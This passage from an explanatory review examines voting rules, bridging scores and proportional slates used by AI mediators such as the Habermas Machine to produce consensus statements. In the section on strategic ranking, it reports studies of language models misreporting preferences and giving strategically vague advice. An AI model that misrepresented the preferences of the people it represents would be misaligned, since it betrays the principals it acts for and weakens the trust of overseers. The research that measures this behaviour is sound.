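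Chooi and colleagues also question whether a rule should ignore copies. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which participants regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects it, just as it would if there were only one neutral statement. They think the rarity of the insult should count against it.

Whether they are right depends on where the drafts come from. In their experiments, each draft is written from the viewpoint of a different simulated voter, so a common kind of statement reflects a common kind of voter. The Habermas Machine's drafts all come from one generator that receives all the opinions, so 99 similar drafts may reflect only the generator's tendencies. Ignoring copies seems safer for that design.

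### Simulated and real elections

The Habermas Machine applies the Schulze method at two stages. It first runs four simulated elections, each of which selects one of 16 drafts using a reward model's predictions of how participants would rank them. Participants then rank the four selected statements themselves, and the Schulze method combines their rankings to choose the winner.

The simulated stage is needed because 16 statements are too many for people to read and compare. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the trial against human mediators, so 16 would total about 2,000 words and four about 500. Sixteen statements also form 120 possible pairs, while four form six.

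A win in the simulated election shows only that the system predicted the group would prefer a draft to 15 others. It is not evidence that anyone does prefer it, however many simulated ballots the program counts. To test whether selection helps, researchers have to show people both selected and unselected drafts. Tessler and colleagues based their finding that selection mattered most on such a comparison.

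The two stages also differ in which mistakes people can correct. If the reward model overrates a draft, participants will see it and can rank it last. If it underrates a draft, participants never see it and cannot vote for it. How often this happens depends on how accurately the model predicts preferences. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct the errors.

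Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that language models in such systems both write the collective statements and infer the preferences used to choose among them. They argue that groups should use the results to explore what they think, not as binding decisions. The Habermas Machine partly addresses this concern by holding a real election, in which people make the final choice.

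A real election supports a stronger but still narrow claim that this group's rankings favoured this statement over the other three. In a group of five, a three-to-two majority flips if one tired participant swaps two statements. Rankings from hundreds of groups are much better evidence of which system writes preferable statements than one group's ranking is of which statement suits that group. The four finalists may well be alike, since they all won elections based on the same predicted preferences, so even a clear winner may have won because of small differences in wording.

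### Ranking strategically

Participants may not rank honestly. In the earlier example of nine people whose preferences form a cycle, X and Y tie on 10 points under the Borda count. If one person whose true ranking is X, Y, Z submits X, Z, Y instead, Y drops to 9 and X wins outright.

Voters can manipulate the Schulze method too. In the same example it elects X, the last choice of the three people who rank Y, Z, X. If all three submit Z, Y, X instead, Z beats both of the others by five to four and wins, so the three get their second choice instead of their last.

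The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that strategic voting is possible under every voting rule that involves no chance, allows any of at least three candidates to win, and doesn't simply follow one fixed voter. For some set of preferences, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. According to the explainer on LessWrong, the Habermas Machine's designers chose the Schulze method partly because it is robust to strategic voting, but the theorem implies that it can't be immune.

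The theorem shows that opportunities for strategic ranking exist, but not that they are common or that people notice them. To use one, a participant needs a good idea of how the others will vote. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people ranked privately, never spoke to one another, and had little personal stake in the result, so strategic ranking is probably a minor problem in those data. It would matter more if the statement became policy or if the same people met every month.

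The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, because under majority rule nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Participants therefore have no reason to vote strategically in their final choice between the first winner and the revised winner, or in the trial against human mediators, where they saw only one statement from each source. They also can't falsify ballots in the simulated election, because the reward model fills them in. They can influence that stage only through the opinions they write.

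If AI representatives rank statements for people, as *Habermolt* proposes, their honesty also matters, because a model could compare every possible ballot and choose a false one strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 600 small elections. In half of them, a false ballot would give the voter a better result. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether a model missed an opportunity, found one, or submitted a false ballot for no benefit. The paper reports scores only for simple comparison strategies, not for any language model. Submitting a random ballot succeeds in 22% of the elections where success is possible, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to show skill. The five voting rules tested include the Borda count but not the Schulze method.

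Related experiments give mixed hints. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models on procedures that use stated preferences to assign people to places, such as those at schools. Under the Boston mechanism, which is known to reward false preferences, the models often misreported in some set-ups and frequently benefited from doing so. Under two procedures where lying cannot help, they mostly reported their true preferences.

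*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. The reasoning models could work out the strategically vague answer when told how many categories it should have, but without that information the models gave answers from which the truth was easy to recover. Honesty was also the better strategy in that game, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if deception were the better strategy. Neither experiment involved voting on statements, but together they suggest that researchers shouldn't assume AI representatives will rank statements honestly under a rule that rewards dishonest ranking.

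### Who writes the drafts, and how many

The discussion so far has taken the pool of candidates as given, but the pool can change the result, because even a losing statement can affect which of the others wins. In the nine-person example, X wins when all three statements are available. If the generator had never written Y, Z would have beaten X by five to four.

A statement's win rate also depends on which statements it is compared with. A draft that ties with its only rival has a win rate of 50%. Adding three drafts that everyone likes less raises its win rate to 87.5%, even though the draft itself is unchanged. An experimenter who reports a high win rate needs to say which statements were in the comparison.

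Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing diverse statements, beyond preventing exact duplicates. They would like the pool to reflect the balance of views in the group, with individual statements leaning in different directions. They note that counting votes fairly doesn't help people whose views aren't represented by any of the candidate statements.

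Chooi and colleagues judge how many drafts are enough using a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives each group of participants veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of participants can veto a statement if they all prefer the same set of drafts to it and that set makes up more than 70% of what the generator would write. In practice, the researchers allow some slack, ε (epsilon), which raises the 70% threshold to 70% plus ε.

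They prove that if the generator writes

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

independent drafts, at least one will meet the standard with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a 95% chance and a slack of 5 percentage points, that comes to 60 drafts. With 16 drafts, the formula guarantees a slack of only about 19 points, so the same 30% might need to agree on 89% of possible drafts before they could veto a statement. These are worst-case figures, and a typical pool should do better. Identifying which draft qualifies is harder than producing one, because the number of drafts needed grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε.

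They also compared voting rules by this standard, using 100 voters and 100 statements simulated by a language model for each election. Each rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements to choose a statement for all 100 voters. The score is the smallest slack at which the chosen statement passes, so lower is better. On abortion, the Borda count averaged 0.008 and the Schulze method 0.011. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, averaged 0.020. Choosing the statement with the most first places averaged 0.087, which was worse than picking a statement at random (0.061).

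A rule designed to satisfy the veto standard scored close to zero, as expected. The gap between Borda and Schulze is small and the voters were simulated, so this is weak evidence for replacing one with the other. The poor result for counting first-place rankings is more useful because it held on all six topics. When each draft represents the views of one kind of person, the draft with the most first-place rankings is often a bad choice for everyone else.

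Chooi and colleagues' guarantees cover only the kinds of statement that the generator tends to write. If it would never propose the Sunday trial on Market Street, neither 60 drafts nor 6,000 will include it. However, participants who have read the winner can use the critique stage to ask for something that none of the drafts included.

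## Support from minorities and across opinion groups

An overall support rate can hide a group that rejects the statement. Suppose 100 people, 80 residents and 20 shopkeepers, consider two statements about Market Street.

| | Statement P | Statement Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the 80 residents | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement among the 20 shopkeepers | 20% | 65% |
| Overall agreement | 76% | 69% |
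| Lowest group's agreement rate | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Product of the two rates | 0.18 | 0.455 |

P has more supporters, but only four of the 20 shopkeepers agree with it. The last two rows are bridging scores, which are high only when every group supports the statement. Q ranks first on both.

### Three bridging scores

The simplest bridging score is the agreement rate in the least supportive group:

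$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_{G} a(s,G)$$

Here *a(s, G)* is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. This is the Rawlsian rule applied to whole groups instead of individual members of one small group.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used this score to write guidelines for AI assistants. They ran collective dialogues, online sessions in which participants answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Nobody can vote on every answer, so the platform, Remesh, predicts the missing votes. Revel and Pénigaud give the reported accuracy of these predictions as 75% to 80%. The researchers picked the answers with the highest scores in their lowest-scoring group, and GPT-4 turned them into policy clauses. After experts and a second sample of the public suggested changes, about 1,000 Americans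 voted on each guideline.

| Guideline | Overall support | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

The groups covered age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Prediction errors could have affected which ideas entered the guidelines, but the support figures come from people's own votes.

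The lowest of many measured support rates tends to be too low, because it often comes from a group whose sample happened to include unusually few supporters. If true support for a guideline were 75% in each of 20 groups, and 50 people were sampled from each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 64%. The problem is worst for small groups. If the 20 shopkeepers were a sample from a larger population, a measured rate of 65% would have a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 82%.

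Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used to consult the public on regulating Uber, multiplies the groups' agreement rates instead:

$$C(s)=\prod_{G} a(s,G)$$

Polis users submit short comments and vote on other people's. The software sorts voters into clusters with similar voting records, then multiplies the clusters' rates of agreement with a comment to get a score called "group-informed consensus". Before multiplying, it adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each cluster's count, so that a cluster with a single vote doesn't register as 0% or 100%.

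The product and the lowest-group score can rank statements differently. A statement with 100% support in one group and 50% in the other has a product of 0.50, while one with 60% in both has a product of 0.36 but a higher lowest-group score (60% rather than 50%). This happens because high support in one group can offset low support in another when the two are multiplied. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. For example, 80% support in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Products are therefore comparable only between statements scored on the same groups.

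The third score comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X. Users write notes that add context to posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, restate the model behind it in terms of agreement:

$$\hat v(s,p)\approx \mu+i_p+i_s+f_p f_s$$

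The left side is person *p*'s predicted vote on statement *s*, where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree. The first two terms on the right are the general tendency to agree with any statement and this person's own tendency to do so. The last term multiplies the person's position on the main line of disagreement by the statement's slant along that line, and it is positive when the person and the statement are on the same side. The remaining term, the statement's intercept *i*ₛ, measures support that neither the statement's slant nor these tendencies to agree explain. A computer estimates all these numbers from the votes, without data on who belongs to which group.

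A simplified version shows how this works. Place the residents at 1 and the shopkeepers at −1, and set the first two terms to zero. The residents' average vote on P is 0.8 and the shopkeepers' is −0.6, which gives an intercept of 0.1 and a slant of 0.7. For Q the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so the intercept is 0.35 and the slant 0.05. Q wins again, because the intercept here is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, however many people each group has. (A real fit would give different numbers, since the program also has to estimate where people stand and pulls its estimates towards zero.)

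But a midpoint can be high even when one group is against the statement. A statement R supported by all the residents and 40% of the shopkeepers would have an intercept of 0.4 and rank above Q, although most shopkeepers do not agree with it. Anyone who uses the intercept to find common ground should also check the slant.

### Which groups?

All these scores depend on how the researcher divides people up. Suppose that half the residents and half the shopkeepers are women, and that men and women in each group vote alike. If the researcher compares men with women instead, P has 76% support in both groups and Q has 69%. P now scores higher than Q on lowest-group support, and the results no longer show the shopkeepers' objection.

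Demographic scores could also miss a shared objection to the 2023 guidelines. A quarter of the sample did not support the medical guideline, and if those people shared an objection but were spread fairly evenly over ages, religions and parties, no demographic score would reveal them. Each guideline had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. These party figures are the most reassuring, because party is more closely related to opinion than age is.

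Polis and Community Notes avoid this problem by learning the divisions from the votes, so they can find a bloc that nobody thought to look for. However, the divisions then depend on which statements people happened to vote on and on the software's settings. Revel and Pénigaud report a more serious concern that the fitting procedure in Community Notes seems to place people at two poles even when their votes are not polarised. A high intercept might then mean that a note bridges a divide created by the fitting procedure.

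They also point out that a bridging score can favour a statement that few people like. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support another. A score based on the least supportive group ranks the second statement higher, although about two-thirds of each party do not support it. In their extreme case, two parties of 100 people each disagree about everything, except for a couple of views shared by one member of each party. Those views would rank as the most bridging, with 1% support on each side. The remedy is to report the score as well as the ranking, and to require a minimum level of support.

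When participants state their own group, they can also manipulate the score by claiming a false one. A bridging score protects a small group by giving it something close to a veto, which gives outsiders a reason to pose as members. Suppose ten residents who oppose Q falsely register as shopkeepers. Q's support among "shopkeepers" falls from 13 of 20 to 13 of 30, and its lowest-group score drops from 0.65 to 0.43, although nobody has changed their mind and overall support stays at 69%.

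### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues (2025) used bridging scores during a war. From April to July 2024 they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and more than 100 of its peacebuilders. They chose three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Dividing participants only into Israelis and Palestinians could have marginalised the last group, whose members may not fully identify with either side. With Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate group, their low support for a statement could determine its lowest-group score, just as low support from either of the other groups could.

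Each group first held a dialogue of its own about its values, its hopes and its red lines, meaning acts that would make further talks impossible. Some of these matched. Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as a line the other side must not cross, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians as a line they would not cross themselves. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English:

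1. Participants answered questions and voted on one another's answers, and the software predicted the missing votes.
2. The team kept every answer that passed at least one of two tests. One required a lowest-group score above a cut-off. The other required the answer's slant and intercept to lie within a set distance of a target, which was a slant of 0 and an intercept of 2.
3. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed these answers into short statements, which language experts and representatives of each side reviewed.
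4. Participants rated their agreement with every final statement on a 5-point scale and ranked the statements. Only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as agreement.

The team used two tests because each compensates for a weakness of the other. With many demographic groups, a wrong prediction about one group could eliminate a statement that had support across the main divide. The Community Notes test doesn't depend on those groups, and its target penalises slant. In the Market Street example, this penalty puts Q back ahead of R. The paper does not give values for the two cut-offs, so another team could not reproduce the selection exactly.

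Five of the final statements were demands to world leaders, and agreement within each statement's least supportive group ranged from 90% to 94%. For five messages to people in the region, it ranged from 84% to 96%. These figures are much higher than those for the American guidelines, even though the subject looks much harder.

The rankings show that people can agree with a statement almost unanimously without thinking it the most important thing to say. The team used instant-runoff voting and averaged first-place shares across the three groups to give them equal influence. Among the five regional messages, the one recognising both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest agreement in its least supportive group, at 96%, but ranked fourth. A demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest on the same measure, at 84%, but ranked second.

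The participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so the results are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. The team published only a selection of its results: findings from the separate dialogues that had helped the joint one, and joint statements meant for outside audiences. It gave no separate figures for each side. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 40 members, and one person's vote moved a group's rate by 2.5 points. The study had no comparison group, and people who agreed to take part may have shared most of these views beforehand. It does establish that the procedure can work under these conditions, at a time when many people doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. Konya and colleagues warn that scores based only on agreement tend to favour bland statements, which is a reason to measure specificity separately.

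### Minority weight in the text

A bridging score needs enough people in each group to calculate a rate, but the minority in a Habermas Machine group of five is only one or two people. Tessler and colleagues therefore estimated how far the text itself leaned towards the minority, using the line they had drawn between the embeddings of "agree" and "disagree" for each question.

They first identified the minority from the ratings of the position statement, according to which side of neutral each person was on. They then treated the location of the group statement on the line as a weighted average of the locations of the members' opinions:

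$$x_{\text{statement}}\approx\sum_{j} w_j x_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

The minority weight is the sum of the minority members' weights *w*. For example, suppose three members' opinions lie at 1 and two lie at 0. A statement at 0.6 has a minority weight of 0.4, which equals the minority's share of the group, while a statement at 0.5 has a minority weight of 0.5, which is more than that share. The researchers estimated the weights across many groups at once, separately for each kind of split (such as one against four), and averaged the results.

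Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, so the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes the objections into account. This explanation fits the figures, and it would mean that a mediator without a critique stage gives minorities less weight.

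This is good evidence that the machine did not just write down the majority's view. It is weaker evidence of fairness, because a statement's position on one line shows only how far it leans towards yes or no. If the group is split over closing Market Street, a paragraph saying that "views differ" would fall near the middle and appear to give the minority a lot of weight, even though it contains none of the minority's reasons. A statement could also adopt the minority's conclusion for reasons that the minority rejects.

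The average can also hide differences between rounds. If half the statements gave the minority a weight of 0.58 and the other half gave it none, the average would still be 0.29. The measure also doesn't show what weight would be fair. Proportional weight makes sense for a summary of opinions, but if a consensus statement should contain only what everyone can accept, even one member's firm objection should keep a claim out.

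Outside raters compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, and their judgments came closer to measuring inclusion than the embedding result does. Their ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements included the minority view, but they thought the machine captured the majority's perspective better. This is consistent with the embedding result, because a text can lean towards the minority without outperforming a human mediator's, but it's a reason not to read 0.36 as evidence that the machine is especially good at including dissenters.

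### Several statements instead of one

When a group is deeply divided, any single statement may leave some people out or say very little. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a slate of statements, each representing a different part of the group. Their standard for a good slate is balanced justified representation.

Suppose *n* people are to have a slate of *k* statements. The researcher assigns each person to one statement, and each statement gets an equal number of people, *n/k* (rounded up or down if necessary). The slate fails if at least *n/k* people could point to some other statement that they would all rate at or above a certain level, while every one of them rates their assigned statement below that level. In symbols, the slate passes if there is an assignment ω for which no coalition *S*, statement *t* and level θ satisfy all three conditions:

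$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(t)\ge\theta\ \text{ for all } i\in S,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for all } i\in S$$

Here *u* is a person's rating and ω(*i*) is the statement assigned to person *i*. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 members to claim a statement, and there are exactly 20 shopkeepers. If they would all give "Keep the street open" a 6, the slate must assign at least one of them a statement that person rates 6 or higher.

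The guarantee is fairly weak even for a large enough group, because satisfying one of the 20 people prevents a violation. A stronger rule would reject a slate whenever *n/k* people all preferred some other statement to the ones assigned to them, without requiring a common level. But Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no slate can satisfy that rule.

They also give a procedure that always meets the weaker standard if a language model can write the best statement on request and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. The procedure finds the statement and group of *n/k* people for which the group's lowest rating of the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, removes those people, and repeats with whoever is left.

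To prove this, take any coalition of *n/k* people who would all rate some statement at least 6, and consider the first round that removes one of them. The whole coalition was still available at the start of that round, so the procedure could have chosen their statement and achieved a lowest rating of at least 6. Whatever it chose must have had a lowest rating at least as high, so the removed member rates their assigned statement at least 6, and the coalition has no complaint.

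In August 2024 the researchers tested the method on abortion policy. They asked 100 people in the United States for detailed written views and used GPT-4o to produce a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated how well each statement captured their view, on a 7-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

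Of these 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their assigned statement. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement after seeing their ratings, to make the average rating as high as possible. The result therefore shows that most people felt well represented by at least one statement on the slate. It is not comparable with an endorsement rate for one consensus statement, because any of the 84 may detest the other four statements.

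A fairer comparison is with a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the opinions. Under the same kind of assignment, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented by that slate. The elaborate procedure raised that number by six, so most of its success came from having five statements and a capable model.

Fish and colleagues tested proportionality by checking whether any statement from one slate could attract a coalition of people dissatisfied with the other. The largest coalition against their own slate had five members, and the largest against the simple slate had nine. A violation requires 20, so neither slate failed. But the check covered only five alternatives per slate, and a statement that nobody wrote might have attracted more people. For important decisions, the researchers suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the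 slate, and adopting the slate only if the votes reveal no violation.

### Word limits and imperfect models

A slate with a fixed number of statements can still be any length, and its guarantee assumes that the model makes no mistakes. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addresses both problems. It sets a word limit for the whole slate and gives each person an equal share of it. With 100 people and 200 words, each person's share is two words, so 20 people can claim a 40-word statement.

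Their example of why balance matters is a group in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two short statements of equal length would give everyone something to agree with, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The balanced standard requires the majority's opinion to fill nine-tenths of the space.

They also prove how prediction errors weaken the guarantee. If every predicted rating is within β points of the true one, and the model otherwise writes ideal statements, members of a large enough coalition may be assigned statements up to 2β points below the level they could all have had. No procedure can guarantee a smaller loss. This loss can be large in practice. With errors of up to one point, 20 people who would all rate an unwritten statement 6 might each be assigned one they rate 4. In the abortion study, the average prediction error was 0.93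 points on a 7-point scale, and many individual errors were probably larger.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, average satisfaction ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 for PROSE and from 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods, although two of the 16 differences could be due to chance. For each dataset, they also sampled 100 statements that PROSE had generated. Between 5% and 19% of these revealed a violation in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

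GPT-4o, not the reviewers or residents, supplied the satisfaction scores for these slates, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used to predict ratings while building the slates. The researchers cite the relatively low correlation between the two sets of predictions as a sign that the evaluation was independent. But both prompts were meant to predict the same people's ratings, so a low correlation also suggests that at least one predicted them poorly, and only ratings from real people could show which.

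## Informativeness, clarity and specificity

A mediator can win support for a statement by making it commit to very little. Suppose the mediator on Market Street has two drafts:

- The loose draft: "The council should take reasonable steps to make Market Street safer while supporting local shops."
- The detailed draft: "From 1 May, the council should close Market Street to motor vehicles from 10 am to 4 pm every Sunday for six months. Ambulances and drivers with disabled parking permits may still enter. The council should pay for the barriers out of its parking income."

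All five neighbours could give the loose draft a 6. Those who want to close the street would read "reasonable steps" as including a closure, while those who don't would think of a new pedestrian crossing. They would not discover this disagreement until the council acted. The detailed draft gives everyone something to object to, so it might well lose on endorsement ratings, rankings and bridging scores, even though it is the only one the council could carry out as written.

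The evidence on whether vagueness wins support is more mixed than this example suggests, although Konya et al. and Tessler et al. have both warned about bland statements and their worry is plausible.

### Four ways to leave something open

People call a text "vague" for several different reasons, and each needs a different repair.

| Problem | What the text leaves open | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
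| Vagueness | Where a term with one meaning stops applying | "Heavy traffic" | Set a threshold, such as 500 vehicles an hour |
| Ambiguity | Which of several meanings applies | "Safer" (fewer crashes or less crime) | Choose one meaning |
| Generality | Which members of a broad class the group has in mind | "Vehicles" | Name a narrower class, if the group means one |
| Omission | A matter that the text never mentions | Who pays for the barriers | Add it |

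*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, using the examples "tall" and "harmful". "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes a person tall, even though everyone knows what the word means. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A word can be both, since someone who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts. Generality is often not a problem. For example, a ban on all vehicles in the whole town centre is more general than the detailed draft but just as easy to apply.

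Leaving a term open can also be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a risk they call coalition fracture, in which people who could work together under an open term can no longer do so once somebody fixes its meaning. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) add in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that ambiguity lets a law adapt to new technology and lets people who share a goal put off arguing about the details.

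Vague wording can postpone an argument, but the argument may be worse when it comes. Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum failed by about one percentage point, on a question that left real doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough. A consensus statement can be more open if it only sets the agenda for the next meeting than if an official has to carry it out.

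### What outside raters noticed

In the trial against human mediators, Tessler and colleagues had the 155 outside raters judge the statements on nine dimensions, with five raters for each statement. These are the results that the article reports in its main text:

| Judgement of the statement | Machine compared with human mediators | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Odds of a higher rating about 57% greater | 0.001 |
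| Illogical | Odds about 23% lower | 0.022 |
| Captures the majority's perspective | Odds about 25% greater | 0.037 |
| Represents the writer's individual opinion | Odds about 20% lower | 0.028 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No statistical difference | |
| Includes the minority view | No statistical difference | |
| Polarising | No statistical difference | |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference, but testing nine dimensions gives nine chances to get such a value by luck. A simple correction divides 0.05 by nine, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Only the result for "clear and informative" falls below it, so the other three differences are better treated as suggestive.

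The article's abstract and research summary present these results a little more favourably than its body does. The abstract says participants found the machine's statements "more informative, clear, and unbiased", but in the body these judgements come from the outside raters. The research summary says the machine's statements had higher "perceived fairness", although the raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions. The closest support for that claim is that the machine's statements seemed less like one writer's personal view.

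The article gives a single figure for "clear and informative", but a statement can be clear without being informative. "Close the street", for example, tells a reader almost nothing about the issue or the group. Length may also have helped the machine's statements, which averaged 126 words against 105 and so had more room for information.

An informative statement doesn't have to commit to a policy either. A mediator could write: "About 4,000 cars a day use Market Street, and there have been nine crashes since 2020. Three of us want to close it, and two fear that the shops would lose trade. We ask the council to consider all of this." A reader would learn a good deal about the street and the neighbours, but the council could do anything or nothing and still comply. The outside raters' judgement is good evidence that the machine wrote readable, informative text, but researchers need a separate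 score to find out whether the text commits to anything.

### The Agora rubric

The *Agora* study uses such a score as part of a rubric with four dimensions:

| Dimension | Points | How a statement earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (V) | 0 or 1 | 1 for a genuine policy statement, 0 for nonsense or an attempt to manipulate the scoring model |
| Specificity (S) | 0 to 3 | 0 for an aspiration ("Hiring should be fair to everyone"), 1 for a direction ("Minimum wage should be raised"), 2 for at least one concrete parameter ("Raise the minimum wage to $15"), 3 for several parameters, often linked, such as an amount and who pays it |
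| Justification (J) | 0 to 2 | 0 for no reason, 1 for a weak or implied reason, 2 for at least one complete reason |
| Perspective acknowledgement (P) | 0 or 1 | 1 for mentioning or accommodating a competing concern |

The researchers adapted the specificity scale from a scheme for coding laws, and the last two dimensions from an index of the quality of political debate. They combine the scores as follows:

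$$Q=V\times\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3}+\frac{J}{2}+P\right)$$

They weight the three parts equally because they found no strong theoretical reason to favour one. But the scales have different numbers of steps, so mentioning a competing concern adds 0.33 to the total, while one more step of specificity adds only 0.11. On my reading of the rubric's examples,

 the loose draft has a specificity of 0 but earns the point for perspectives, because it mentions the shops, so its total is 0.33. A bare "The council should close Market Street on Sundays" scores 2 for specificity and nothing else, for a total of 0.22. The emptier statement wins. Anyone who wants to know whether a statement commits to something should read the specificity score by itself.

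The study's 44 participants, all students at US universities, drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. They tried to win as much support as possible from 90 people the researchers had interviewed earlier. GPT-4.1 used each interview to predict how much that person would support the student's latest draft. Some students could click on an interviewee and hear clips explaining that person's view, while the control group saw only how support was distributed. Students could revise as often as they liked, and those whose proposals won the most support received a $50 bonus.

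| Average score | With interview clips | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Combined quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Specificity (0 to 3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Justification (0 to 2) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Perspective acknowledgement (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The difference in combined quality falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). Among the separate dimensions, only perspective acknowledgement differs significantly after correction for multiple tests, and it accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap in combined quality. Hearing people explain themselves apparently led students to mention other people's concerns. It had no clear effect on how specific the students were, though a small effect could easily go undetected with 44 people.

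The support figures are more relevant to the worry about empty statements, because the control group won about as much support with statements of lower measured quality. Both groups started near 50% predicted support and finished at about 70% to 75%. In interviews afterwards, one control student described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning of the statement". A student who had heard the clips concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

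When only support counts, some people try to win it by obscuring or removing content. It is less certain whether the tactic would work on real people, because the students were trying to increase the support predicted by GPT-4.1. The researchers checked its predictions against the interviewees' own positions on the two original policies and found them correct 82% of the time, but a model could predict those positions correctly and still be wrong about support for a cleverly reworded draft.

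Specificity also depends on the question. Students who heard the clips averaged about 2.0 on the minimum wage and 1.3 on hiring, and the control group had a similar gap. The researchers suggest that students knew more about the minimum wage, and note that everyone did that topic first. The rubric probably contributes too, because a wage is a number, and naming a number is enough for 2 points. Specificity comparisons are safest between statements on the same question.

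### Does specificity cost support?

*Habermolt* describes a trade-off between broad agreement and specificity. A statement that every participant recognises as their own has to stay close to the views they already share, which pushes it towards generic language. Naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline commits the statement to a position that some of them will reject.

The paper compares ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using the same ten deliberations from a public website where AI agents represent their users. Two large language model (LLM) judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the statements in place of human raters. Neither model had written any of the statements.

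For representativeness, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then decided whether that agent would prefer the method's statement or a baseline statement. The judge made each comparison twice, with the order of the statements reversed the second time, and only consistent verdicts counted. The score is the method's win rate, so the baseline gets 0.50 by definition.

Actionability scores run from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle scores 1, and one that proposes a kind of action without saying who would carry it out scores 2. A concrete measure that lacks something important, such as a timeline, scores 3. A statement scores 4 if it names an actor, an action and at least one binding condition, so that a civil servant could draft a regulation from it, and 5 if it reads like existing legislation.

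| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call, baseline prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model call, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze winner | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
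| Same rankings, Bradley-Terry winner | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The other five methods did worse on representativeness, with scores from 0.11 to 0.42, and none scored above 2.3 for actionability.

Both the GPT and Claude judges rated the statements produced with the "be specific" prompt as much more actionable, but their representativeness scores moved in opposite directions. The GPT judge's score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, as expected from the trade-off between specificity and representativeness. The Claude judge's score rose to 0.87, so by its ratings the more specific statements were better on both measures. The paper's main chart averages the two scores to about 0.57, which is far from either one.

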